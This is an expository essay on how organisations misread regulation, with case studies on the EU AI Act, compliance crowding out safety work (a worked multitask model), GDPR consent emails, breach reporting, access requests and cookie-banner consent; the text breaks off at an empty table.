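# How organisations misread AI regulation, and whether compliance work displaces safety work

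## What it means to misread a regulation, and how compliance could displace safety

In spring 2018, shortly before the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, began to apply, organisations sent people many emails asking them to renew their consent to receiving email. The law did not require this where existing consents already met the new standard, as the UK's deputy information commissioner, Steve Wood, explained in a post that the payroll institute CIPP reprinted in *Do I need to get fresh consent for everything under GDPR?* (2018). Mistakes like this raise the question of whether the work organisations do to comply with a complicated law reduces the harm the law addresses, or takes time away from work that would.

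Regulation of this sort places duties on organisations, such as obtaining consent, keeping records, testing a product or reporting an accident. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a large recent example. It bans some uses of artificial intelligence and attaches heavy duties to others. The duties differ for those who build a system and those who use one, and they begin in stages over several years. An organisation has to work out which parts apply to it, either alone or with the help of lawyers, consultants and software.

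An organisation misreads a rule when it acts on a belief about the rule's requirements that contradicts the rule's text or the guidance of the authority in charge of it. Over-reading means doing something one wrongly believes the rule requires, such as sending the needless consent emails. Under-reading means leaving a duty undone because one wrongly believes that it does not apply, or does not apply yet.

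### Five things an organisation can get wrong

An organisation can be wrong about whether the law applies to it at all. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched the public pages of Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, for references to the AI Act. The owner of one model had written that it was not a "general-purpose AI model", a class with its own duties, because its training had used less computing power than the Act's threshold of 10²³ operations. The Act's definition contains no such threshold. The number comes from non-binding European Commission guidelines, which offer it only as an indication. The owner may still have been right about the model, but a model outside the definition escapes only the duties for general-purpose models. Any duties that arise from its use, in recruitment for example, remain.

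An organisation can also misread its own role. The AI Act separates providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market under their own name, from deployers, who use one professionally, and it places many more obligations on providers. In *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, a guide for organisations outside the EU, Okoro and Radeljić (2026) point out that a company may take on a provider's responsibilities by rebranding someone else's system, substantially modifying it or changing its purpose. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) ran six invented cases, including a recruitment tool and a spam filter, through eight online compliance questionnaires. Many of the 48 resulting reports did not establish which role the user had.

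Careful work can get dates wrong too. In October 2026, Okoro and Radeljić wrote that duties for high-risk systems began to apply on 2 August 2026, with a date of 2 August 2027 for those built into regulated products. (High-risk systems are those in categories such as recruitment or credit scoring, which carry the Act's heaviest duties short of a ban.) But an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, had come into force on 27 July and postponed both dates. *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and August 2028.

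Organisations can also misread what a duty requires. The AI Act obliges providers and deployers to take measures that support their staff's "AI literacy", meaning roughly the knowledge needed to use AI sensibly. The amended article, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds that they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual. A company that sets every employee an exam because it thinks the law demands a pass mark is over-reading the duty, though the exam may still be a good idea.

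Finally, a project owner can misjudge what evidence the law requires by thinking that a short statement about compliance is enough. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 1,394 project description pages on Hugging Face that mention the Act, out of more than four million. Of these, 1,129 make a claim about compliance or responsibility, typically in a sentence or a paragraph. The claims mostly cover who is responsible and leave out how anyone complies, so a reader cannot tell whether the project does comply.

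Some of these errors are easier to detect than others. A company that misunderstands what counts as adequate proof still leaves a file in which an inspector can find faults. One that wrongly thinks the law does not apply to it produces nothing to inspect, which makes errors of scope both the most consequential and the hardest to count. The search found nine Hugging Face pages that denied the Act applied, but it could not detect owners who assumed the same without saying so.

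### Telling a mistake from a choice

An organisation can depart from a rule without misreading it. Some organisations read strategically, choosing the interpretation that suits them while knowing that other interpretations are at least as plausible. Others read the rule correctly and break it.

The test for misreading is to find a passage in the regulation or the official guidance of the time that contradicts what the organisation believed, then check how the organisation responded when somebody pointed it out. A mistaken organisation tends to change course, though it may complain about the money already spent.

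Whether a reading is strategic depends on what the organisation knew, so the best evidence is a legal memo setting out the alternatives, or an earlier public statement in which the same company read the rule the other way. Outsiders seldom have such evidence, but they can look at the direction of the errors. Honest mistakes should sometimes cost the organisation money and sometimes save it, so a company whose doubtful readings all save it money invites suspicion. The pattern isn't proof, because people can sincerely believe what is convenient, and a sincere belief that the text contradicts is still a misreading.

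Plain non-compliance is a mismatch between what an organisation does and what it understands the rule to require. If a company agrees that a duty binds it, and agrees on the date and the content, but misses the deadline because money was short or the chance of a fine was small, the failure does not come from how it interpreted the rule.

The text and guidance also leave some questions open. Organisations can't misread these, because there is no answer to contradict, but most strategic reading happens here. Okoro and Radeljić list several such questions under the AI Act, such as when a system's output counts as "used" in the EU, or how much modification turns a customer into a provider. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) treats this legal uncertainty as a feature of the Act that gives companies, auditors, technical experts and authorities room to negotiate what abstract requirements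 mean.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Clearer guidance corrects misreading, but it does little about strategic reading except remove the excuse, and it does nothing about a company that understands its duty and ignores it.

### Why staggered dates invite error

Phased obligations are duties within one law that start to apply on different dates. Legislators use them to give organisations time to prepare. When a duty starts to apply can depend on what the organisation does, which system is involved, and sometimes when that system first went on sale. For instance, the AI Act's duty to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form has applied since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market by then have until 2 December.

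Readers can also confuse a duty's application date, when it becomes binding, with its enforcement date, the later day from which an authority can act on breaches. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine those providers until a year later. A provider that mistook the second date for the first would have spent that year in breach without knowing it.

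Dates also change, and the old ones stay in guides, slide decks and software. People shorten the news of a postponement when they pass it on. The AI Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties but kept the duties that were already in force. It also added prohibitions, which apply from December 2026, on certain systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who have not consented. A manager who heard only that Europe had delayed its AI law would miss these new prohibitions.

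The technical standards meant to help providers of high-risk systems comply may also arrive late. The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the head of a European law) in the Council of the EU's text mention delays in preparing them. Without the standards, an organisation has to guess how to comply or wait, and waiting looks much like under-reading.

*From Obligation to Specification* (2026) asked 15 practitioners when the AI Act's obligations would reach their projects. Answers ranged from "already applicable" to one to three years away. The sample is too small to represent the industry, and some of the spread may be correct because the projects differ. When duties are phased in, it can be hard to tell whether a colleague with a different date in mind is wrong or works on a different product.

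### Edelman's argument: organisations help to make the rules they follow

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, argued in *Working Law* (2016) that a law's meaning can change because it comes partly from the organisations the law governs. She studied American law against workplace discrimination and called this process legal endogeneity.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade discrimination in very general terms and left open what an employer should do about it. Personnel managers and lawyers, some of whom had reason to exaggerate the legal risk, filled the gap with written policies, grievance procedures and training. These spread until respectable employers were expected to have them. When employees sued, the employer's lawyers pointed to these measures as signs of good faith. Judges, who define compliance case by case and largely in response to what the parties present, came to accept a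 policy's existence as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, so the personnel departments' interpretation of the law in effect became the law.

The theory predicts that this will happen where the law is ambiguous, where nobody has a clear measure of the outcome, and where professional intermediaries stand between the law and those it binds. The evidence comes from court opinions. *When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, found that grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies became symbols of compliance first within organisations and then in judges' reasoning. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, by Edelman, Krieger and Best, applied logistic regression to a representative sample of federal opinions from the 35 years after the 1964 Act. Employers were much more likely to win where judges relied on such structures without examining whether they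 worked. That result is partly built in, since a judge who infers fairness from a policy will tend to rule for the employer that has it. It establishes that the inference decides cases, but we cannot tell from the opinions how often the inference was false.

Edelman's argument also complicates the definition of misreading. If enough organisations share a convenient error for long enough, courts may adopt it, and then it is no longer an error. Any claim that an organisation misread a regulation therefore needs to refer to the text and guidance as they stood when it acted.

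Company practice could shape the law more directly for AI than it did for employment. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) applies Edelman's idea to AI rules and warns of companies that win deference with policies, trainings and review boards that change little in practice, though it also holds that legal form by itself makes governance more predictable and easier to accept. The AI Act also formalises a process that Edelman found happening informally. A provider that follows an official "harmonised standard" gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities take it to have met the matching duty unless someone shows otherwise. European standardisation organisations write these standards, and people from industry sit on their committees. However, the Commission requests the standards and can publish its own guidance, a check that American employers did not face to the same degree,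 so a private reading of the law needs more than repetition to prevail.

### Crowding out, worked with numbers

An organisation can read a rule correctly and still become less safe if the people who write the compliance documents would otherwise have been finding faults. Crowding out happens when compliance work causes an organisation to do less real risk-reduction work than it would have done without the rule.

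The standard tool for thinking about how compliance could displace safety is the multitask model in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). A principal, such as an employer, pays an agent, such as a worker, to do several tasks but can measure performance on only some of them. The paper's running example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Tests capture basic skills but miss curiosity and creative thinking, and a teacher who is paid by test scores has less time to encourage these.

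They prove an extreme version using the example of a building contractor. The homeowner values punctuality, which is easy to measure, and care and attention to detail, which are not. A job done without any care is worth nothing. For a flat fee, the contractor will work a certain number of hours and does not mind how they are divided between the two. If the contract offers any bonus for punctuality, the contractor will spend every hour on it and none on care, making the job worthless. The best contract therefore contains no bonus, even though punctuality is valuable and measurable.

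The result depends on the two kinds of effort competing for the same hours. In the more general version, with one measured task and one that nobody can measure, the best rate of reward for the measured task is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the value to the principal of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, C₂₂ (a positive number) is how fast the unmeasured task gets harder as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the reward should be lower. If doing one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should be higher. Much of the argument about compliance and safety is an argument about that sign.

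In the regulatory version of the model, a regulator replaces the employer and fines replace bonuses. The regulator can check whether an organisation has produced its documents, but mostly cannot check whether it has made its product less dangerous.

Suppose a firm has a risk team with 100 hours to spend. If the team puts s hours into risk work, such as testing systems and fixing what breaks, that work is worth 20√s to the firm, so each additional hour adds less than the one before. Each hour of paperwork is worth b, the fine or lost contract it averts. The total value of the team's work is then 20√s + b(100 − s). One more hour of risk work adds about 10/√s, so the team shifts hours into paperwork while 10/√s is less than b and stops at s = 100/b².

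At b = 1 that gives 100 hours, so the team spends all its time on risk work and none on paperwork. At b = 2 it gives 25 hours. The team now spends the other 75 on documents, and the value of its risk work falls from 200 to 100. Nobody has been foolish or dishonest, and the firm gets 250 in total, compared with the 200 it would have had by ignoring the rule.

If the firm can instead hire as many people as it likes at a cost of 1 an hour, an hour of paperwork no longer has to come out of risk work. The firm does each kind of work until another hour would be worth no more than it costs. For risk work that means 10/√s = 1, or s = 100, whatever the value of b. If the rule calls for 75 hours of paperwork worth 2 each, the firm pays for 75 more hours and still does 100 hours of risk work.

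So compliance can crowd out safety work only when there is a limit that money does not quickly remove, such as a small pool of specialists, the attention of senior managers or the weeks left before a launch. Anyone who claims that compliance displaces safety should be able to name the limit that causes it. The law itself may create one, because a shared deadline sends every affected firm to hire the same experts at the same time. If that raises the price of an hour from 1 to 1.25, each firm's risk work falls to 64 hours, even though each can hire freely.

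Paperwork can also help, because someone who has to write down how a system could fail may notice a risk they had missed. Suppose this raises the value of risk work from 20√s to 30√s. If the firm can hire at a cost of 1 an hour, it now sets 15/√s = 1, and risk work rises to 225 hours. If the team is stuck at 100 hours and b = 2, risk work falls from 100 hours to about 56, but its value rises from 200 before the rule to about 225.

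| Situation | Hours of risk work | Worth of that work to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours, paperwork worth 1 an hour | 100 | 200 |
| 100 hours, paperwork worth 2 an hour | 25 | 100 |
| Free hiring at 1 an hour | 100 | 200 |
| Free hiring, and paperwork turns up risks | 225 | 450 |
| 100 hours, paperwork worth 2 and turns up risks | 56 | 225 |

In the example, 20√s is the value of risk work to the firm, but much of the harm from a dangerous product falls on other people. A firm that bears little of the harm will do little risk work to begin with, so a rule has little to crowd out. The argument therefore applies best to companies that already do serious safety work voluntarily.

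The other concerns an obvious fix, which is to split the jobs so that one person has the tasks that are easy to measure and another has the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive this fix themselves. A company that sets up a separate compliance department does roughly this, and it protects the risk team's hours. But the person who spots a danger while filling in a form is then less likely to be someone who can act on it, so the gain from 20 to 30 may be lost.

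### What would count as evidence

To show that a rule crowded out safety work, one would need evidence that safety work at the affected firms fell after the rule took effect, compared with similar firms it did not bind, along with signs that the same people had moved from safety work to compliance. Staggered start dates help, since firms bound early can be compared with firms bound later. If compliance budgets grew while safety work stayed level, the rule only added expense. If safety work grew too, and staff could point to faults that the paperwork revealed or budgets they won by citing the law, the rule crowded safety work in. Hours alone can mislead, as the last row of the table shows, so a count of dangerous faults found and fixed is a better measure.

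Very little evidence of this quality exists for AI. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on making AI products fair, safe and accountable. They think the prospect of regulation can push companies to expand this work, and they urge lawmakers to use that effect while warning against rules that reward procedure over substance. But 106 of the studies rest on interviews and only two are controlled experiments, so although they are good evidence of what practitioners experience, they can't reliably show what practitioners would have done without the rule.

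In the survey of 15 practitioners, seven spent less than ten hours a month on regulatory obligations such as the AI Act and the GDPR. So little paperwork can hardly displace much safety work, though most of the Act's heavy duties did not yet apply at the time.

For the companies that build the most capable models, even the baseline is missing. Besides staff, their scarce resource is computing power, which they divide among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) finds that the companies do not yet keep the records needed to audit this division. Even with those records, somebody would have to decide how to classify safety research that also makes models more capable.

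### False assurance

Even when documents take no time away from safety work, they can do harm by creating false assurance. This is the belief, based on a document or a completed procedure, that a risk is under control when it is not. In the example, the risk team might keep its full 100 hours, but the board might see a complete file and bring the launch forward or cancel the outside test.

Tao and colleagues worry most that the AI Act checkers may foster a "false sense of compliance". The 12 tools they studied covered the Act's risk categories fairly well but were much weaker on the duties about data, robustness and cybersecurity, where most of the protection lies. The tools' reports often repeated the legal obligation as advice, without naming a responsible person or a next step. The most popular tool had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. The study examined the tools and not their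 users, so it doesn't show whether a reassuring report led anyone to skip a safeguard.

Detecting false assurance would take different evidence from the time sheets that reveal crowding out. Researchers would need to find a gap between the compliance file and the actual state of the system, and a person who relied on the file to make a decision, such as an inspector who passed over a site, a manager who approved a release, or a judge who took the existence of a policy as proof that it worked. Hiring more compliance staff relieves crowding out but can make false assurance worse, because a larger department produces fuller and more convincing files.

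## The GDPR's May 2018 deadline: needless consent emails and over-reported breaches

The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and nearly all of it began to apply on 25 May 2018. Many organisations misread it despite having two years' notice and a single main start date.

Under the GDPR, an organisation that uses information about identifiable people needs one of six legal grounds. These are the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal duty, the protection of someone's life, a public task, and the organisation's own "legitimate interests", unless the person's interests outweigh them. A shop can therefore use a customer's address to deliver a parcel without asking for consent. The belief that everything needed consent was common enough that Elizabeth Denham, then head of the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote a post against it, *Consent is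 not the 'silver bullet' for GDPR compliance* (2017).

### When an email asking for consent was needless, useful or unlawful

Marketing emails also fall under an older British law, the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations of 2003. A firm may send them only to people who have specifically agreed to receive them, or to its own customers for similar products, provided it offered a simple way to opt out at the time of purchase and in every message since. The GDPR left this rule in place but raised the standard for valid consent, for instance by requiring organisations to make consent easy to withdraw. Government Business' *Setting the record straight on GDPR* explained that organisations had to refresh any old consent that fell short of the new standard.

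Whether a firm should have sent the email therefore depended on its history with each person on the list.

| Person on the mailing list | Did the firm need new consent? | Effect of an email asking for it |
|---|---|---|
| Had given consent that met the new standard | No | Needless |
| Was a customer who had always had the chance to opt out | No | Needless |
| Had given consent that was valid before but fell short of the new standard | Yes | Useful, and lawful until 25 May 2018 |
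| Had never consented and was not a customer, or had opted out | Yes | Unlawful, because the request was itself marketing |

Firms had good reason to email only the third kind of person. They had to do so before the deadline, because afterwards the old consent would not cover even an email asking for new consent, which helps to explain why so many of these emails arrived in the same few weeks. Needless emails could also harm the sender, because most people ignore such messages, and a firm that took silence for refusal stopped contacting people it was entitled to email.

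In March 2017, more than a year before the deadline, the ICO (2017) fined the airline Flybe £70,000 and Honda's European car business £13,000 for unlawful consent emails. Flybe had sent more than 3.3 million emails headed "Are your details correct?", offering the chance to enter a prize draw, to people who had already told it they did not want its marketing. Honda had sent 289,790 emails to clarify whether customers wanted to hear from it. It believed these were customer service messages that helped it comply with data protection law, but it could not show that the recipients had agreed to receive them. The law firm RPC's *ICO issues fines for emails seeking consent to marketing* (2017) adds that Honda's customers had indicated some kind of consent, but a design fault had prevented Honda from recording their specific preferences.

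Honda misread the rule on what counts as marketing. Flybe is a weaker example of misreading, because the ICO found that it had deliberately written to people who had opted out, and nothing in the announcement suggests that Flybe thought this was allowed. The ICO's head of enforcement, Steve Eckersley, warned other businesses that they "can't break one law to get ready for another". Even so, in 2018 the legal blog Panopticon's *Marketing consent emails* was still using the two fines to explain the danger to firms planning to do the same.

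### Breach reports and the 72-hour clock

A personal data breach is a loss, leak or corruption of personal data, such as a stolen laptop or an email sent to the wrong person. Before the GDPR, most British organisations had no legal duty to report one. The GDPR created that duty, except for breaches that are unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.

In a September 2017 post, reprinted by the Policy News Journal (2017), the ICO complained of press stories claiming that organisations would have to report every breach to both the regulator and customers. Mondaq's legal briefing *ICO sets the record straight on data breach reporting under the GDPR* covered the other myths, about the detail required, late reports and fines.

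| Question | The version in circulation | The rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which breaches? | All of them, however trivial | Those likely to put people at risk |
| Who must be told? | The regulator and customers, every time | The regulator, and the people affected if the risk to them is high |
| By when? | Within 72 working hours | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware |
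| With how much detail? | Everything at once | What the organisation knows, with the rest to follow |
| What if the report is late? | Always a fine, and a huge one | A fine is possible but not automatic |

At eight hours a day, 72 working hours take nine working days, or nearly two weeks, compared with three days for 72 consecutive hours. In that time, people whose data has leaked might not know to change a password or watch a bank account.

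In September 2018 James Dipple-Johnstone, the ICO's deputy commissioner for operations, gave the first account of how the breach-reporting duty was working, in his speech *CBI Cyber Security* (2018). The ICO had received around 500 calls a week on its breach line since 25 May. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to an officer that the breach did not meet the threshold for reporting. That comes to more than 2,500 such calls in the sixteen weeks or so after the deadline.

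The share does not measure how many firms had misread the law. Some callers were probably unsure and rang to ask, as the ICO advised. Dipple-Johnstone said organisations over-reported because they wanted to be transparent, wanted to manage what they saw as a risk to themselves, or thought they had to report everything. Only the last is a misreading. Firms with the other two motives may have understood the threshold and preferred to be safe.

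Over-reporting accounted for only part of the increase. In the year before the GDPR, the ICO received 3,156 voluntary breach reports, or about 60 a week, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2018). Subtracting a third of the 500 weekly calls leaves about 330, more than five times as many. Calls and written reports are not quite equivalent, but a gap of that size suggests that the duty led firms to report many breaches they would previously have kept to themselves. Nobody knows how many reportable breaches still went unreported.

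Reporting everything made more work for firms, while counting only working hours gave them more time than the law allowed. Because the errors did not consistently favour firms, they seem to have been honest mistakes.

The needless calls took up officers' and callers' time, but Dipple-Johnstone did not say that they had delayed any serious case. He was more annoyed by calls that met the 72-hour deadline without giving the regulator what it needed to help anyone. In some of these, the caller said that a breach had affected many customers and then explained that the company's general counsel had not authorised them to say more.

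### Access requests: answering the wrong person

The GDPR also lets people ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them, and the organisation usually has a month to answer. This protects people only if the organisation checks who is asking. In 2019 James Pavur and Casey Knerr tested whether organisations do this. Pavur sent requests in Knerr's name, with her agreement, and some organisations gave him her data. *Can Authoritative Governments Abuse the Right to Access?* (2022) reviews several such tests and notes that impersonators obtained personal data in numerous cases.

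*GDPR: When the Right to Access Personal Data Becomes a Threat* (2020) measured how websites handle honest requests. The researchers requested their own personal data and received it from almost 65% of the sites, after 16.4 days on average. They judged 19.6% of the sites' privacy policies not to comply with the law. Some organisations checked identity carefully but then sent the data as plain text or by insecure email. Some returned different amounts of data depending on which right the request cited.

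The GDPR asks firms to take reasonable steps to confirm a requester's identity but does not list those steps, so a firm that used a weak check may have judged poorly without misreading the law. Still, giving personal data to the impostor is the clearest case in the GDPR's early years of a firm doing harm by complying, because ignoring the request would have broken the law but protected the data.

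Asking for a passport or identity card doesn't fully solve the problem. The 2022 paper points out that a state can forge official documents and could use the right of access to spy on dissidents through the online services they use.

### The exemption that small firms mostly do not have

The GDPR requires organisations to keep a record of what personal data they use, why, and with whom they share it. Article 30(5) exempts those with fewer than 250 employees, but PPC Land's *GDPR relaxes record-keeping for companies under 750 employees* notes that the exemption applies only if their use of data is occasional and excludes special categories such as health. It also doesn't cover processing that is likely to put people at risk. Running a monthly payroll is not occasional use, so even a very small employer has to keep some records.

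People often describe the exemption only by its employee threshold. Euronews (2025) wrongly reported in May that companies with fewer than 250 employees were "exempt from the data privacy rules". The exemption has only ever covered record-keeping, and a small firm that believed it was exempt from everything would also have neglected security, breach reports and access requests. It is not known how many firms did this.

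Later that month the European Commission proposed widening the exemption to organisations with fewer than 750 employees and requiring records only for processing likely to pose a high risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Commission was concerned about a "cliff edge" that discouraged firms from growing past 250 staff. Parliament and the member states then raised the limit to fewer than 1,000 employees, with a cap on turnover or assets. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026), member states' ambassadors confirmed the compromise on 26 June 2026. Parliament adopted it in late November, but according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026), it will take effect only once the Council has formally adopted it, so the old exemption still applied at the end of November.

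Isabelle Roccia of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, asked what the change would do in practice and answered, "Barely anything". As Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, explains, firms will still have to work out whether their processing is high-risk, and many of those that must appoint a data protection officer will still have to keep records. She expects others to keep them because they are useful. (She also expected the law to take effect in summer 2026, and a firm that relied on that date would have stopped its records too early.)

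Some evidence supports her view that the records are useful. Dipple-Johnstone said that missing or incomplete records were a common failing in the cases where the ICO had imposed its larger fines, and that its investigators kept hearing "We didn't know we had data there." He was describing firms where something had already gone wrong, so we don't know how many firms with equally bad records avoided trouble.

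### Where the errors came from

Shortly before and just after the GDPR took effect, Sirur, Nurse and Webb (2018), in *Are we there yet?*, interviewed 12 people, most of them senior security or policy staff, about complying with it. Those at large organisations, and at small firms that specialised in security, generally found it manageable. Those at other small firms struggled to work out what the law expected of them. The contrast is plausible, but the evidence about ordinary small firms is thin, because the researchers recruited largely through their own professional circles and only two or three participants came from small firms outside security and privacy.

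The interviews help to separate four causes that are easy to run together.

Most participants found the GDPR readable, but they struggled with its length and with words such as "appropriate". A security executive at a Fortune 500 company liked that word because it made people think about their risks, while some small firms found such wording unclear. The small-firm exemption is the best example of an error that the drafting invited, because its text opens with a simple number and then withdraws most of the exemption.

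**Advisers.** The head of a privacy consultancy complained of people who took a course lasting a couple of days, called themselves experts and gave incorrect advice. This participant competed with them, but others reported similar things, and the penetration-testing firm in the sample was sent a lawyer who seemed to know less about the GDPR than its own staff. None of the participants had been misled by such offers. The regulator, the ICO, also described some of the scaremongering as apparently "commercially driven" in *GDPR is an evolution in data protection, not a burdensome revolution* (2017). People who sell compliance services have an interest in making the law sound more demanding than it is, so their advice should mostly lead organisations to over-read it.

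Fear of fines explains why some firms reported trivial breaches to protect themselves, and clearer guidance about the reporting threshold would not have changed their minds. The GDPR raised the maximum fine from £500,000 in the UK to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Denham addressed this fear in the first of her posts about GDPR myths. According to Ropes & Gray's *ICO goes myth busting* (2017), one false claim she cited was that fines would put cleaners and gardeners out of business. By September 2018 the ICO had not fined anyone under the new law.

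Several participants said that the ICO published its guidance too close to the deadline, which hurt small firms most because they relied on it. An official UK survey that the researchers cite found that only 38% of businesses were aware of the GDPR in the run-up to the deadline. But the right answers on the most common errors were public well before then. The Honda fine came 14 months before the deadline, and the post on breach reporting came eight months before. Those mistakes can't have been caused by late guidance, but they could have happened because firms started late. A firm that first looked into the GDPR in April 2018 had little time to find what the regulator had written the year before.

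Anyone who looked could find guidance correcting the errors about consent and breaches. Dipple-Johnstone expected over-reporting to fade as firms got used to the reporting threshold. The mistake about small firms lasted much longer, as the Euronews report shows.

The interviews also contain a little evidence on whether the work made anyone's data safer. Firms that mapped where their data went found risky practices they had not known about, often by employees who did not know better. Most of the small firms found this mapping very hard, so they were the least likely to make these discoveries.

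## Cookie banners: consent on paper and tracking in practice

In spring 2018 many organisations asked for consent that they did not need. Websites did need consent to track their visitors, but many never obtained it in a form that the law accepts.

Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some keep items in a shopping basket or keep a user logged in. Others hold an identifying number that lets an advertising company recognise the same browser on many sites and build a record of what its user reads and buys.

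### What valid consent requires

The EU's ePrivacy Directive, as amended in 2009, requires a site to get consent before it stores or reads anything on a visitor's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the visitor has asked for. A site therefore needs consent for an advertising cookie but not for a shopping basket cookie. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a clear action.

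A site has to wait for an answer before it sets tracking cookies, and scrolling down the page does not count as one. Optional boxes must start unticked, which is explicit in one of the GDPR's recitals.

The law was less settled on whether a banner with an "accept" button also needs a "reject" button beside it. The British and French regulators said it does. But Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, quote Italian guidelines from 2021 under which a visitor's first action on a site could be to give consent but never to refuse it.

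### What the banners did

Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, followed the 500 most popular sites in each of the 28 EU member states through most of 2018. Between January and the end of May, the share of sites with a cookie banner rose from 46.1% to 62.1%, and among sites with Irish addresses it rose from 17.3% to 87.5%. The share with a privacy policy rose by about five percentage points to 84.5%, and half of the sites updated their policies in May.

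The amount of tracking stayed the same. Of more than 6,500 sites, 147 stopped using tracking code and 37 began asking for explicit consent before switching it on. Most of the rest tracked visitors unless they objected.

Sixteen months after the GDPR deadline, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, used software to record the design of banners on 680 of the 10,000 most visited sites in the UK. To meet their minimum requirements, a site had to ask for consent through an explicit act, make rejecting everything take no more clicks than accepting everything, and leave optional boxes unticked. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. About a third treated something other than an explicit choice as consent, most often simply visiting the site. Half had no button for rejecting everything, and 56.2% ticked optional boxes in advance.

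The same researchers then tested whether banner design affected consent. They recruited 40 people in the United States, where real European banners would not interfere, and gave them a browser extension that showed consent pop-ups as they browsed normally. Each participant saw eight designs four times each and was told to answer as they preferred. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Only 6.9% of interactions went beyond the first page, so participants rarely reached a button placed further in. They were mostly students and graduates who were new to these pop-ups, so the effect may differ in size among Europeans who see several a day.

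In *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, Matte, Bielova and Santos (2019) checked whether cookie banners correctly record visitors' choices. They studied banners built on the Transparency and Consent Framework, a technical standard that the advertising trade body IAB Europe published in April 2018. Under this framework, the banner saves a record of the purposes and companies the visitor has agreed to, and advertisers on the page read that record. Because the format is public, the researchers could compare the record with the visitor's actual choice.

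Matte and colleagues found 1,426 sites with such banners. On 141 of them, the code recorded consent before the visitor had done anything. They examined 560 sites more closely and found 38 that offered no way to refuse. Of the 508 where they could refuse, 236 had preselected options, and 27 recorded full consent after a refusal. They call all of these suspected violations, since only a court could settle each case.

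Refusing reduced tracking only modestly compared with accepting. An average page sent 22.5 requests to known tracking companies before the visitor answered, 28.8 after a refusal and 39.6 after an acceptance. The researchers think the number rose after a refusal because some advertising code waits for an answer of any kind before it loads.

Even visitors who read the banner often could not learn what they were agreeing to. Santos and Rossi (2021), in *Cookie Banners, What's the Purpose?*, examined about 400 banners on popular English-language sites and judged that 89% broke the law. In 61%, the stated purpose was too vague, for example improving the "user experience".

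### How consent vendors spread a default

Few site owners write their own banners. They install one from a consent vendor, a company or open-source project that supplies the banner and its code. In Dimova and colleagues' sample, the share of sites using a vendor rose from 11.6% in 2018 to 40.3% in 2024, when three vendors held about 62% of the market.

Degeling and colleagues examined 28 cookie-banner products, most of them by installing them on a test site, and found that the easiest banner to install was one that the law did not accept. A site owner could display a notice and assume agreement just by adding a piece of code, but holding cookies back until the visitor agreed often meant changing how the rest of the site worked. Deleting another company's cookies after a refusal was harder still, because browsers do not let one site delete another's cookies, so the other company had to cooperate.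 Owners who took the easiest route therefore adopted a reading of the law in which silence counted as consent, even if they had never thought about it.

Many site owners kept the vendor's default settings. By default, banners on the advertising framework listed every company registered with it, including hundreds that the site did not use. Degeling and colleagues sampled 24 of these banners and found only two with a shortened list. Nouwens and colleagues found that at least half of the 279 sites using the vendor Quantcast listed exactly 542 companies.

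Whether a site waited for the visitor's choice also depended heavily on its banner vendor. In the tests by Matte and colleagues, 37 of the 50 sites using OneTrust recorded consent before the visitor had chosen, compared with 6 of the 174 using Quantcast. The site owners' views of the law probably didn't differ that much between the two groups.

Errors could also spread between sites, because the framework let vendors store a visitor's consent in a shared cookie that other vendors could read. Twenty sites recorded consent in that cookie after the visitor had refused, so other sites could then rely on consent the visitor had not given.

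Vendors had a commercial reason to favour acceptance. OneTrust advertised that its banners would help publishers "maximize user opt-in". But vendors did not dictate the result, since website owners could change the settings, and nearly all of the large vendors had some clients whose banners passed the three minimum tests. Matte and colleagues hold vendors and owners jointly responsible.

### Whether tracking fell

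Tracking is hard to measure once a law requires sites to ask for consent. *Characterising Third Party Cookie Usage in the EU after GDPR* (2019) found 10% fewer third-party cookies, which are set by outside companies, on UK sites after May 2018. But *The Internet with Privacy Policies* (2021) points out that measuring software usually doesn't click "accept". It therefore misses trackers that load only after a user consents, which exaggerates falls in tracking.

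Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018 through a connection that made them look like a user in France. They counted the outside technology companies each site used, such as advertising networks and audience measurement firms, and measured how far the sites' choices were concentrated on a few large companies.

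| Change since before the GDPR | One week after the deadline | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
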